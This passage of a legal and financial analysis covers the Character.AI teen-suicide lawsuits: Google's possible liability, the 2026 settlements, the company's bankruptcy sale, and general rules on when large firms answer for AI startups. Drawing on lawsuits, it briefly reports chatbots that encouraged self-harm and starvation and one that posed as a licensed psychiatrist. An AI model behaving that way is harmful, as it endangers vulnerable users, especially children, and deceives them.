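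The defendants had a good argument on the second condition, since hardly any court had considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. FIRE urged Conway to let a higher court decide, warning that her ruling might otherwise go unreviewed for years. Two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

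Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to analyse the family's factual allegations to review her ruling. Early appeals are meant for questions of law that a court can answer without getting into disputed facts.

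Conway's refusal mattered less to Google than to the startup. The groups supporting an appeal were mainly interested in free speech, a defence all the defendants shared. An appeal limited to that question could have ended some or all of the claims, but it would not have tested her view that Google might be a parts supplier or an accomplice.

### The evidence and the founders

Garcia's amended complaint of 1 July 2025 added Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a plaintiff. Over the next few months, the parties publicly argued mostly about whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders.

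The family's lawyers sent Shazeer their first requests for evidence on 28 May. By 19 August he had handed over about 430 documents, according to court papers that Garcia attached to her Senate testimony. The lawyers also questioned both founders under oath.

Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025) reported that both men asked again in August to be dismissed from the case. Shazeer argued that the alter ego theory requires a company based in Florida, and that the startup was a Delaware company with its main office in California. He also said it had been a real business, with its own board, accountants, payroll and offices. He argued that even if he had founded it to avoid Google's safety rules, Florida law would not treat that as the kind of fraud or sham that lets a court look past a company to its owner.

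The family's lawyers replied that a federal appeals court had already applied the alter ego theory to an out-of-state company in 2021. They also argued that Shazeer could be sued in Florida without that theory, because he had personally directed the conduct that harmed Sewell. They said he was chief executive, sole director and majority shareholder, with "absolute" control.

Shazeer swore that he became a minority shareholder when the March 2023 funding round closed. If so, he held a minority of the shares the whole time Sewell used the app. The lawyers cited his own testimony to claim the opposite, but he may have been describing an earlier period.

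This argument weakened the Texas families' allegation that Google "directed and controlled" the app's design, because the more completely Shazeer ran the startup, the less control Google probably had. The plaintiffs' lawyers could still argue that Google supplied a part or knowingly helped, since neither theory requires control.

The court let the founders file further replies in September, according to *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (Mealey's, 2025). In early December, the parties were still disputing whether one founder could leave the suit, according to *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues* (Capriel, 2025). They settled a month later.

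Very little evidence about Google's role became public in this period. The family's September filing cites the 2024 licence agreement and Shazeer's testimony about Google's attitude to chatbots, but most of the details are blacked out. The visible text shows that Shazeer made "more than" some amount from the deal, but the amount is hidden. The fullest public account of the two companies' dealings is still Shazeer's declaration, which favours Google.

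Some of the secrecy came from Character Technologies, not Google. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had seen her son's final words but she had not, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

If the case had continued, a jury would probably not have heard it before the second half of 2026, because requests for summary judgment would normally have followed the May deadline for gathering evidence.

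### The January filings

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court in Orlando that they had "agreed to a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", as quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). This means that a neutral mediator, who could not impose a result, had helped them negotiate, and that they had agreed to settle but still had to complete the final terms.

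The agreement in Garcia's case covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google, according to Duffy. The defendants also settled the other four suits, in Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan (2026) noted in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings did not disclose the terms and contained no admission of liability.

Conway dismissed Garcia's case the same day. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement, or to reopen the case if they had good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Judges often close a case before the settlement paperwork is finished. This takes the case off the court's active list, and the family can return to court if the deal falls apart.

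About a week later, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Character.AI jointly announced a "comprehensive settlement in principle" of the families' claims against "Character.ai and others", according to the statement Legal Newsline published. Google was presumably among the "others", since the law center said it had also settled its claims against Google. Google did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

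The statement praised steps the startup had already taken on teen safety and said that the families and the company would keep working together, but it made no specific new promise. The most important of those steps, the end of open-ended chats for under-18s, took effect about six weeks before the settlement. Confidential terms could include more, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep unpublished promises.

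### Whether the settlement was completed

The 90 days ran out on 7 April 2026. On 10 April the court granted the parties' request for more time to seek a final judgment or reopen the case, according to an 11 June order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. That order records no final judgment, and there seems to have been no later public announcement that the settlements are complete.

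That order was about lawyers' fees. In February an Orlando firm, Newsome Law, had claimed a share of what it called a pending settlement and complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The firm said that one of Garcia's lawyers had been its employee when that lawyer signed an agreement with the family in February 2025. The court found this "demonstrably untrue". The lawyer was then working for another firm with the same majority owner, and Newsome Law could not produce a signed agreement. The court threw out the claim without saying how much money was at stake.

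A judge commonly has to approve the settlement of a child's claim, because a child cannot sign away legal rights as an adult can, and a parent may be tempted to accept too little or keep too much. The judge looks at the amount, the lawyers' share and how the money will be kept until the child grows up. At least three of the six children, B.R., T.S. and Nina, were still minors in January 2026. Whether judges have approved their settlements does not appear to be public.

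It is also unknown who agreed to pay. Google, the startup, the founders or their insurers could have paid some or all of the money. A defendant can be released from a lawsuit without paying if someone else pays enough to satisfy the family.

### What a settlement means in law

A settlement is a contract in which the families give up their claims and the defendants give something in return, usually money. No judge or jury decides whether Google supplied a defective part or knew that Character.AI was dangerous.

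The agreement also sets no precedent. If another family sued Google over Character.AI, Google could deny everything again, and the new family would have to prove its case from the beginning. Most settlements include an express statement that the defendant admits nothing. The final documents here are not public, but they would normally include one.

Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also limits what the next family could tell a jury. A party cannot use a settlement, a settlement offer, or statements made during negotiations to prove that a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth. Without this rule, companies would have good reason not to settle, because later plaintiffs could use the payment as evidence against them.

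Under the rule, a court may still admit a settlement for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased because of money received under it. The rule also does not protect evidence that exists independently of the settlement talks. If a Google employee wrote an email in 2023 about children using Character.AI, the email would not become inadmissible just because lawyers had discussed it in mediation. But the next family would first have to obtain it, and Garcia's lawyers may not be free to hand over what they received in confidence.

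Lawyers can still cite the May 2025 order, and other judges may find it persuasive, particularly as few courts have considered whether a chatbot app is a product or whether its cloud supplier can be an accomplice. But a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, and Conway herself could have revised this one at any time before final judgment. She was also ruling only on Garcia's allegations, so the order is not proof that Google helped to make Character.AI.

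### Why a defendant that expects to win may still pay

A company may pay to settle a lawsuit even if it did nothing wrong, as a small calculation can show. The numbers here are invented and are not estimates of the real case.

Suppose Google thinks it has an 80% chance of winning at trial and would have to pay $50 million if it lost. A 20% chance of paying $50 million costs $10 million on average. Google would also have to pay its lawyers another $8 million for the trial and an appeal, which in the US it normally could not recover from the other side even if it won. Going to trial would therefore cost Google $18 million on average, so it would save money by settling for anything less.

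Now suppose the family's side agrees about the odds and would spend $3 million on the trial. It can expect to net $10 million minus $3 million, or $7 million. Any settlement between $7 million and $18 million leaves both sides better off than a trial, even though both think Google will probably win.

Google may also worry that losing at trial would encourage other claims. The table shows the average cost of a trial, assuming those claims would cost Google a further $100 million, if it is fairly confident of winning and if it is almost certain.

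| Invented figures, in $ millions | 20% chance of losing | 5% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Average damages, at 50 for a loss | 10 | 2.5 |
| Remaining legal costs | 8 | 8 |
| Average cost of a trial | 18 | 10.5 |
| The same, with 100 in further claims after a loss | 38 | 15.5 |

The calculation leaves out that a company known to pay weak claims will attract more of them, so a large firm that expects many lawsuits may spend more on fighting one than the case is worth. The two sides may also disagree about the odds. If the family thought it had an even chance of winning, it would expect $25 million less $3 million, or $22 million. Even if Google expected no further claims, it would not pay that much, and the case would go to trial.

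### What might have moved Google

The real case had all the elements of this calculation. Google's legal costs were rising in five lawsuits across four states, and one round of negotiations could end all five.

Google's internal documents may have been a bigger concern. The January agreement came four months before the deadline for gathering evidence, and by then Google's lawyers would have had a good idea of what was in its files. The Texas families had alleged that Google studied how people used Character.AI in early 2023. If the files confirmed this and showed that Google found children in danger, it had a strong reason to settle before a jury saw them. But companies with nothing so serious to hide also dislike giving their emails to opposing lawyers, who can make careless remarks look sinister.

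Even if Google's files contained nothing damaging, a jury's verdict would have been hard to predict. The witnesses would have included a mother who found her dying son, and reasonable jurors could disagree on the most important legal questions, such as whether Google had "substantially participated" in putting its technology into the app. Google was also by far the richest defendant.

An appeal was also a risk for Google. Conway's order binds nobody outside the case, but a published decision by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court above her, would bind the federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Google sells computing services to many AI companies, so a ruling that a seller of tailored cloud services can be liable for a customer's chatbot could have cost it far more than Garcia's claim.

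This last reason is weaker than it looks, because Google could also have won an appeal, which would have protected it in later cases. The defendants had asked for an appeal in 2025. They may have preferred to appeal on free speech grounds, before any evidence came out, than to defend Google's conduct after losing to a jury.

The settlement doesn't show which of these reasons mattered, and knowing the amount would be of limited help because different reasons could justify the same payment. In the invented example, paying $15 million would make sense if Google had a 20% chance of losing and no fear of further claims. It would also make sense if Google had only a 5% chance of losing but worried about further claims. Google might have some damaging documents in its files in the first case and none in the second.

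The settlement amount is secret, and Google has not explained why it agreed to settle. It may have paid nothing. If Character.AI or its insurers provided all the money, ending five lawsuits against it was reason enough for Google to sign.

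## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the claims that remained, 2026

The January settlement covered only the families who had already sued. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, in state court on 8 January 2026, the day after the parties told the Orlando court about the settlement.

### The state suits

Kentucky Attorney General Coleman sued on behalf of the state rather than a particular child. In his *Complaint* (2026), he alleged that the defendants had marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. He also argued that the ban on open-ended chats for under-18s had changed little, because children could get round it with a false birth date.

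The complaint mentions Google repeatedly, but as the more careful company. Coleman alleged that Google had thought the founders' chatbots too dangerous to release and that the two men launched one anyway. Garcia had used the same refusal to argue that Google knew the risks of what it was helping to put on the market. Both could be right if Google was careful in 2021 but careless when it supplied the startup in 2023. But Google's caution is more useful against the founders if Google isn't also a defendant.

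Coleman does not seem to have said publicly why he left Google out. He may have done so because his case is largely about how Character.AI presented the app to consumers, and Google's contact with them came mostly through its app store. He is less likely to have done it to stay in state court. He avoided federal claims, and adding Google would not have let a federal court hear the case on the same ground as Garcia's, that the parties were citizens of different states, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

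Coleman was wrong to allege that the founders knew about the row over Blake Lemoine, the engineer who suggested that LaMDA was sentient, when they left Google. Lemoine went public in June 2022, seven months after they had founded the startup. Coleman also alleged that Shazeer had publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology too dangerous. In the April 2023 interview the complaint quotes, Shazeer made the milder claim that large companies "have concerns around launching products that can say anything".

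In October 2026 Coleman released some passages that he had originally blacked out. They describe chats from 2025 in which characters told one user to starve and encouraged another who was thinking of self-harm (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The complaint does not give these users' ages, though it alleges that some were children. When these chats took place, the founders had been back at Google for months and Garcia had already sued, so the chats are better evidence against the company than against either founder.

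Pennsylvania sued on 1 May 2026. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration said that a character had posed as a psychiatrist and given a fake Pennsylvania licence number. Levy (2026) described a suit against Character Technologies, and Google does not appear to be a defendant. A case about practising medicine without a licence naturally targets the company that runs the chatbot.

It is unclear whether any new family sued Google in 2026. At least one earlier settlement was still unfinished on 31 July, when MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported that both companies had signed agreements with the Colorado minors and were waiting for judges to approve them. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy ten weeks later. If it still owed those families money, they would have to claim it alongside its other creditors. Google would still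 owe them whatever it had promised to pay.

### Why the company ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a court application the next day, the company cited its costs first and said possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators had also contributed, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reported. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debt at more than $50 million.

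Adams gave more detail in a declaration to the court. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its legal costs were enormous but that it could not have sustained the business even without them. The table uses the declaration's figures, which Bot Mutiny took from Koebler's report, with the 2026 totals converted to monthly averages.

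| Item | $ millions a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue in the best month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources in the best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Computing was at its cheapest in 2026, but an average month of it still cost more than the company's best month of revenue. Computing and salaries together cost about $9.5 million a month that year, so even with record revenue and no legal bills, the company would have lost about $4 million a month.

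This supports what the company said about its legal costs, but lawsuits can do damage beyond legal fees. These lawsuits may have deterred investors and buyers, and they helped push the company to restrict its teenage users.

Garcia's estimate of running costs, $30 million a month, was more than double what the company spent on computing in 2024, according to the declaration. She may have included other costs or estimated too high. Her subscriber count implied revenue of about $1.4 million a month, which fits the declaration, where monthly subscription revenue was sometimes below $1 million and never above $2.8 million.

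Adams wrote that the company had cut its losses by renting cheaper chips, adapting freely available models and reducing its staff. The company added advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Many employees left because they doubted that it would survive. Bot Mutiny's account of the declaration does not mention the 2024 deal or who paid for the January settlements, and it is still not publicly known who paid.

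### The auction

Character Technologies had two "stalking horse" bidders, whose offers set the minimum prices for its bankruptcy auction. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million for the app and its user data.

Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character.AI chose it to make the opening bid. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge would approve the bid only if Character.AI named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

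On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general reserved the right to object to the sale, citing "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reported that they wanted the company to address the protection of minors and users' privacy before it sold any data. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They were mainly concerned with what would happen to children's conversations, rather than with compensation for injured children.

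On 2 December the company announced the auction winners in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". Cash makes up $24.7 million of the bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app if that sale does not close.

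The company said it would not transfer any accounts of under-18s to the buyer. It can only hold back accounts it knows belong to children, so it will miss those of children who gave a false age.

Disney won a non-exclusive, perpetual licence and "certain Company claims" for $20 million. It also planned to hire most of Character.AI's staff, according to Harrison Dupré. Google had also taken a non-exclusive licence and hired staff in 2024. Unlike Google's deal, Disney's needs court approval, and the money goes to the bankrupt company for its creditors instead of to its investors.

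The Delaware court has not yet approved either sale. The company expects to complete both around 31 December if the judge agrees at the hearing on 7 and 8 December.

The two bids include $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts, and the bankruptcy will use up some of that money. If the company kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month, it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and the end of December, not counting fees for its bankruptcy lawyers and bankers. Anyone with an injury claim would compete for what remained, unless the company had insurance that covered the claim.

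### What "free and clear" means for an injury claim

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* says the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Buyers will pay more for a business if they do not have to take on the seller's old lawsuits.

Suppose the app harmed a girl in 2025 and her parents have not yet sued. If the company had sold the app without going bankrupt, her parents could have sued the company and perhaps the buyer, arguing that the buyer was carrying on the same business. A free and clear order is meant to block the claim against the buyer. The girl would still have a claim, but she could collect only from what the bankrupt company had left, including the money from the sale.

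The Bankruptcy Code lets a company sell property free of other people's "interests" in it, and lawyers have long argued about whether those interests include injury claims. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware reads the word broadly. In 2003 it held that American Airlines had bought Trans World Airlines' assets free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees.

The order may not bind people who had no fair chance to object. General Motors sold its main business through bankruptcy in 2009. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company, because the old one had not given them proper notice of the sale. The girl's parents could make a similar argument if they did not yet know the app had harmed her. Character Technologies would probably answer that it could not write to people it did not know about, and that it had published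 the notice on its website.

The buyer would be liable for its own conduct. If Smirks and Pangs ran the app carelessly in 2027 and another child came to harm, that child's family could sue it as they could any other company.

None of this protects Google, which is accused of its own wrongdoing, because the sale order would cover only the buyers and what they bought. Google could not normally get a release from the claims through the startup's bankruptcy either. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in the case of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, that a bankruptcy plan could not free the company's owners from lawsuits without the claimants' consent.

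### Why a second defendant matters when the first is bankrupt

A bankruptcy filing automatically stops most private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue cases that enforce safety and consumer laws, though they cannot collect money from the company in the ordinary way. Claims against other defendants normally continue. If Garcia's case had still been running in October 2026, she would have had to stop pursuing Character Technologies but could probably have continued against Google and, if the court had jurisdiction over them, the founders.

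Google also had the money to pay damages. How much that would have helped a family depends on how the law divides damages between defendants. Under one rule, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full amount from either defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share has to seek the excess from the other.

Suppose a jury awards a family $20 million and finds the startup 75% at fault and Google 25%. The startup is bankrupt and pays its creditors 20 cents on the dollar. These numbers are invented.

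| Invented figures, in $ millions | Each pays only its own share | Either can be made to pay all |
|---|---|---|
| The startup finally pays | 3 | 3 |
| Google finally pays | 5 | 17 |
| The family receives | 8 | 20 |

If each defendant pays only its own share, the startup owes $15 million but pays $3 million, and the family loses the other $12 million. If the family can collect the full amount from either defendant, it takes $20 million from Google. Google then claims $15 million from the startup and gets $3 million, so Google loses the $12 million instead.

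The four states where the families sued have different rules, and none simply makes every defendant liable for everything:

- **Florida** makes each defendant pay only its own share in negligence and product liability cases.
- **Texas** does the same, except that a defendant more than 50% responsible can have to pay everything.
- **Colorado** also limits each defendant to its own share, unless the defendants deliberately pursued a common plan to do wrong.
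- **New York** can make any defendant pay all the economic losses, such as medical bills. A defendant that is 50% or less to blame generally pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

The next table shows the most Google could have to pay at two levels of blame if $4 million of the hypothetical verdict is for economic losses and $16 million is for pain and suffering. The amounts are calculated without limits on damages, such as Colorado's cap on compensation for pain and suffering.

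| Google's maximum, in $ millions | Google 25% to blame | Google 60% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 5 | 12 |
| Texas | 5 | 20 |
| Colorado | 5 | 12 |
| New York | 8 | 20 |

A jury would probably have assigned more of the fault to the company that designed and ran the app than to one that supplied it. Google could then have paid its own share of the damages, but outside New York it usually would not have had to cover Character.AI's. The families' lawyers had argued that Google could spread the cost of the injuries, but these rules would have left much of that cost with the families once the startup failed.

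Exceptions might have changed this. Florida's rule does not cover intentional wrongs, so Garcia might have argued that Google committed one by knowingly helping the startup. Google would have replied that the underlying wrong was a defective product, and that liability for a defective product does not require intent.

The Colorado exception gave the families there a reason to prove that Google and the founders had planned the startup together. If they could show a deliberate common plan to do wrong, Google might have had to pay the startup's share too. The public evidence for such a plan is weak.

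### Was the startup a shell?

Garcia had alleged that the 2024 deal left a shell with 18 months of funding. The company operated for 26 months before it filed for bankruptcy, and it was not an empty shell even then. It still had an app that at least two bidders wanted, and the winning bid was more than three times the opening offer.

Character.AI must also have had a lot of money after the deal. If its computing costs stayed at the 2024 average for the rest of that year, it spent about $245 million on computing from August 2024 through August 2026. Even if it had matched its best month of revenue every month, it would have taken in about $133 million. The other $112 million, and the money for salaries and lawyers, had to come from cash it already held, new funding or unpaid bills. Its debts could account for part of this but probably not all. Shazeer's statement that he believed the company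 had enough for "multiple years" seems more accurate than Garcia's figure of 18 months.

High running costs can explain the company's failure without assuming that anyone planned to abandon it. Adams wrote that the company had "at all times" struggled to make a profit, which includes the years before Google paid for the licence. The deal may have slowed its losses, because the company stopped developing its own large models and its computing bill fell by about half.

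The bankruptcy gives more support to a narrower complaint, that the deal left the company unable to pay for harm it might have caused. The startup needed money for its running costs, but those costs do not explain why it had so little left after a $2.7 billion deal. Most of that money reportedly went to shareholders. A tenth of the deal's $2.5 billion valuation of the company would have covered more than two years of losses at the 2026 rate, or paid for a substantial fund for injured users.

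The investors would have had little reason to approve a deal that left all the money in the company, and no family had sued yet. But given Google's reported warning about teenagers' safety, setting aside more money for claims would have been prudent even if nobody was trying to avoid paying them.

Creditors who want to recover some of the 2024 payout may be too late to use the simplest federal rule, which covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. That period begins on 12 October 2024, ten weeks after the company announced the deal. State laws generally allow four years, but federal law protects many payments made through banks for shares from being recovered. The right to bring a recovery claim normally belongs to the bankrupt company. The auction announcement does not identify the "certain Company claims" that Disney is buying, so it is unclear whether they include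 any claim over the payout.

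## When a large firm can be liable for an AI startup it funds, supplies or licenses from

Large technology companies often have ties to AI startups similar to Google's with Character Technologies. Most of these ties carry little legal risk on their own, but the risk grows when the large firm contributes to the product itself, lends its name to it or helps make safety decisions.

Two invented companies, Alder and Finch, can illustrate when a large firm might be liable for a startup's product. Alder is a rich technology company, and Finch is a startup with a companion chatbot. The chatbot encourages a 15-year-old boy to hurt himself, and his parents want to sue Alder as well as Finch, which has little money. Alder's liability would vary somewhat by state because most of the relevant rules are state law.

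### Shares and loans

Suppose first that Alder owns 30% of Finch. That stake alone gives the parents no claim against Alder, and neither would full ownership. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the government wanted a company to pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had polluted. The Supreme Court held that a company is not liable merely because it owns a subsidiary and does what owners normally do, such as choosing directors and supervising budgets.

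In Florida, a plaintiff can still hold the parent liable by proving complete domination and an improper purpose. In its order in Garcia's case, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited a 1995 ruling that found complete domination where a parent's payments let its subsidiary pay bills as they came due. That ruling might worry an investor whose monthly payments keep a failing startup in business, but the plaintiff would also have to prove an improper purpose.

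Under *Bestfoods*, the parent would also be liable for its own conduct if it had itself managed the plant's pollution or waste. Some people held jobs at both companies, and the Court said judges should normally presume that they were acting for the subsidiary when they did its work. But one of the parent's managers had no job at the subsidiary and had played a conspicuous part in its environmental affairs. The Court sent the case back so that lower courts could examine what he had done.

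*Bestfoods* interpreted a federal pollution law, but state courts have used similar reasoning in injury cases. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), two workers died in a refinery fire, and their families blamed budget cuts that the parent company had demanded. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the parent was not liable merely for setting a tight budget, but could be liable if it had forced the cuts through by its own specific directions, without regard for the subsidiary's interests, and could have foreseen the injuries.

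If an Alder executive with no job at Finch ordered Finch to delay age checks until after a launch, the parents could therefore sue over that order, almost regardless of the size of Alder's stake.

A lender is usually at least as well protected from a company's liabilities as a shareholder. The classic exception is *A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981). Cargill had financed a grain dealer in Minnesota, told it how to run its business and required it to get Cargill's consent for larger repairs. The state's Supreme Court held that the dealer had become Cargill's agent, so Cargill had to pay the farmers the dealer owed. The case was about debts, but a company can also be liable for injuries its agent causes. A loan that can turn into shares, like Google's, does not give the lender that kind of control.

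### Cloud services

Next, Alder rents chips to Finch on its standard terms. This adds almost nothing to Alder's risk of liability, because routine services are not substantial help, even when the customer uses them to do wrong.

The Supreme Court reinforced this point two weeks after Judge Conway's order. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of helping dealers who sold to traffickers. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the makers had supplied dishonest dealers in the same way as any others and that failing to police them better did not amount to joining in their crimes.

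That ruling concerned federal law, while Garcia's accomplice claim arose under state law. But Google could still have cited the ruling if the case had gone on, because the Court was applying *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which Conway had also discussed. The ruling would have helped Google less if Garcia had proved that Google had studied this particular app and knew it was hurting children, because the gun makers' knowledge was much more general.

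Suppose Alder's engineers spend three months adjusting its chips and software to run Finch's model. Conway treated such tailoring as a reason to think Google's help went beyond routine service. Eric Goldman's blog suggested that the facts on this point could look quite different once the court had evidence.

The tailoring may matter even less to a claim that Alder is a parts supplier. The component-part test comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its commentary, building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical services or advice about a part is not, by itself, substantial participation in the design of the finished product. Conway cited the rule but did not discuss this commentary.

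What the engineers changed matters more than how long they spent on it. If they only made the chatbot answer faster, they did not make it more dangerous to the boy. But if they helped remove Finch's self-harm filter because it was slowing the chatbot down, they took part in creating the defect.

### The model

Alder's position changes most when it supplies Finch with a language model, because the boy's parents can then argue that Alder made part of the product. If the model was defective when Alder supplied it, they may not have to prove that Alder was careless or knew of the danger.

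The plaintiffs would still have to show that the defect lay in the model. The *Restatement* protects suppliers of parts with many uses, because it would be unfair and inefficient to make them learn enough about every buyer's product to judge its design. A firm that sells sand is not liable just because a builder uses it in a badly designed wall. Alder can compare a general-purpose model to the sand, since the same model may also summarise contracts or write code. The comparison fails if Alder trained the model to act as a devoted romantic partner.

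Courts have already let people sue an AI supplier over what its system did at other companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant said that software Workday supplied to employers had screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, on the theory that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. Discrimination law has its own rules, so the case does not settle who is liable for injuries. But it weakens the argument that only the company using an AI system can be liable for its results.

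### Licences and founders

The next tie runs in the other direction. Alder takes a licence to use Finch's technology, as Google did in 2024. Under the *Restatement*, even a company that buys the assets of a business does not normally take on liability for products the business has already sold. The exceptions are:

- The buyer agreed to take on the liability.
- The sale was a fraudulent way to escape the liability.
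- The sale was in effect a merger.
- The buyer is a continuation of the seller.

Some states go further. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a ladder made by a company that had since sold its factory, name and customer lists and dissolved. The California Supreme Court let him sue the buyer, which was making the same ladders. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Bernard v. Kee Manufacturing* (1982). If both rulings still stand, a family's chances against the buyer of a chatbot business may depend on the state.

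A non-exclusive licence is much less like a purchase than either of those deals, because Finch keeps its app, name and users. The parents' best argument would be that the licence was a disguised way to strip Finch of money before anyone could sue. They would need evidence of that purpose, because a high price paid to shareholders also has innocent explanations. Alder's position would change if it released its own chatbot using Finch's model, since it would then be that chatbot's maker.

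An employer is liable for what its staff do in their work for it, so hiring Finch's founders does not make Alder liable for what they did at Finch. The families suing Google therefore concentrated on what Shazeer and De Freitas had done at Google before they left in 2021, rather than on their decisions at Character.AI.

But the law often treats a company as knowing what its employees know about matters within their jobs. If Finch's founders know that the app is hurting teenagers, and Alder keeps supplying it after hiring them, Alder will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about the harm. This could matter only for harm that happens after the hiring.

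### The brand

Suppose Finch renames its app "Finch by Alder". Under the *Restatement*, a company that sells or distributes someone else's product as its own is liable as if it were the manufacturer. Customers cannot tell who made a supermarket's own-brand kettle, and the supermarket wants them to trust its name.

This rule does not cover a company that only licenses its trademark and does not sell or distribute the product. A trademark licensor can still be liable if it takes a substantial part in designing, making or distributing the product.

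In *Kosters v. Seven-Up* (1979), a federal appeals court upheld a shopper's claim against Seven-Up after a bottle slipped from a cardboard carton and shattered, blinding her in one eye. Seven-Up had not made or sold the carton, but it had approved the design for use with its name. The court relied on a combination of facts: Seven-Up had approved an unsafe product and could have prevented the injury, and the shopper did not know of the danger and trusted the name.

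Character.AI did not carry Google's name, but Google listed the app in its Play store with an age rating and, for a time, an "Editor's Choice" badge. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman who slipped in new shoes sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal had appeared on them. A California appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable for the shoes, but it let her claim that the publisher had been careless in endorsing them. A parent who chose an app because of Google's badge might have a similar claim.

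### Approval of the release

Finally, Alder and Finch set up a joint board that must approve each new model. Alder's reviewers see test results in which the chatbot encourages self-harm, but they approve the model anyway to meet a launch date.

This is the strongest claim. The parents no longer have to argue that Alder is liable for Finch's mistake, because approving the model was Alder's own mistake. Under an older *Restatement* rule, a firm that takes on safety work for another company must do it with reasonable care in certain situations, including when its carelessness increases the danger, when it has taken over a duty the other company owed to the public, and when someone is hurt because people relied on the work. The board's records would also help prove what Alder knew.

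Alder might use two of these conditions to defend itself. If Finch could have released the model without permission, a refusal might have made no difference. And if the board reviewed only the risk of cyberattacks, Alder could say that it never agreed to protect vulnerable teenagers.

The table adds the ties one at a time and compares each with Google's dealings with Character Technologies.

| Tie added | Effect on Alder's exposure | Google and Character Technologies |
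|---|---|---|
| 1. Shares and a loan | Almost none | Google held a convertible note but no shares |
| 2. Standard cloud service | Almost none | Google sold the startup cloud services |
| 3. Tailoring of that service | A little higher, or much higher if it weakens safety | Garcia alleged tailoring, but not to weaken safety |
| 4. Alder's own model | Much higher | Garcia alleged this, and Shazeer denied it under oath |
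| 5. A licence to Finch's technology | Almost no change | Google took one in August 2024 |
| 6. Finch's founders as employees | No change for earlier harm, perhaps higher for later harm | Google rehired both founders in August 2024 |
| 7. Alder's name on the app | Higher, and equal to a maker's if Alder also distributes the app as its own | Google put its name only on the store and the badge |
| 8. Approval of a release Alder knows is dangerous | Much higher | No public evidence shows that Google approved a release |

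### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft is the closest real counterpart to Alder. It has invested heavily in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and supplied much of its computing power. In December 2025 it became a defendant in a wrongful death suit. Edelson (2026), the law firm that filed the suit, describes it as the first against an AI chatbot maker to name Microsoft.

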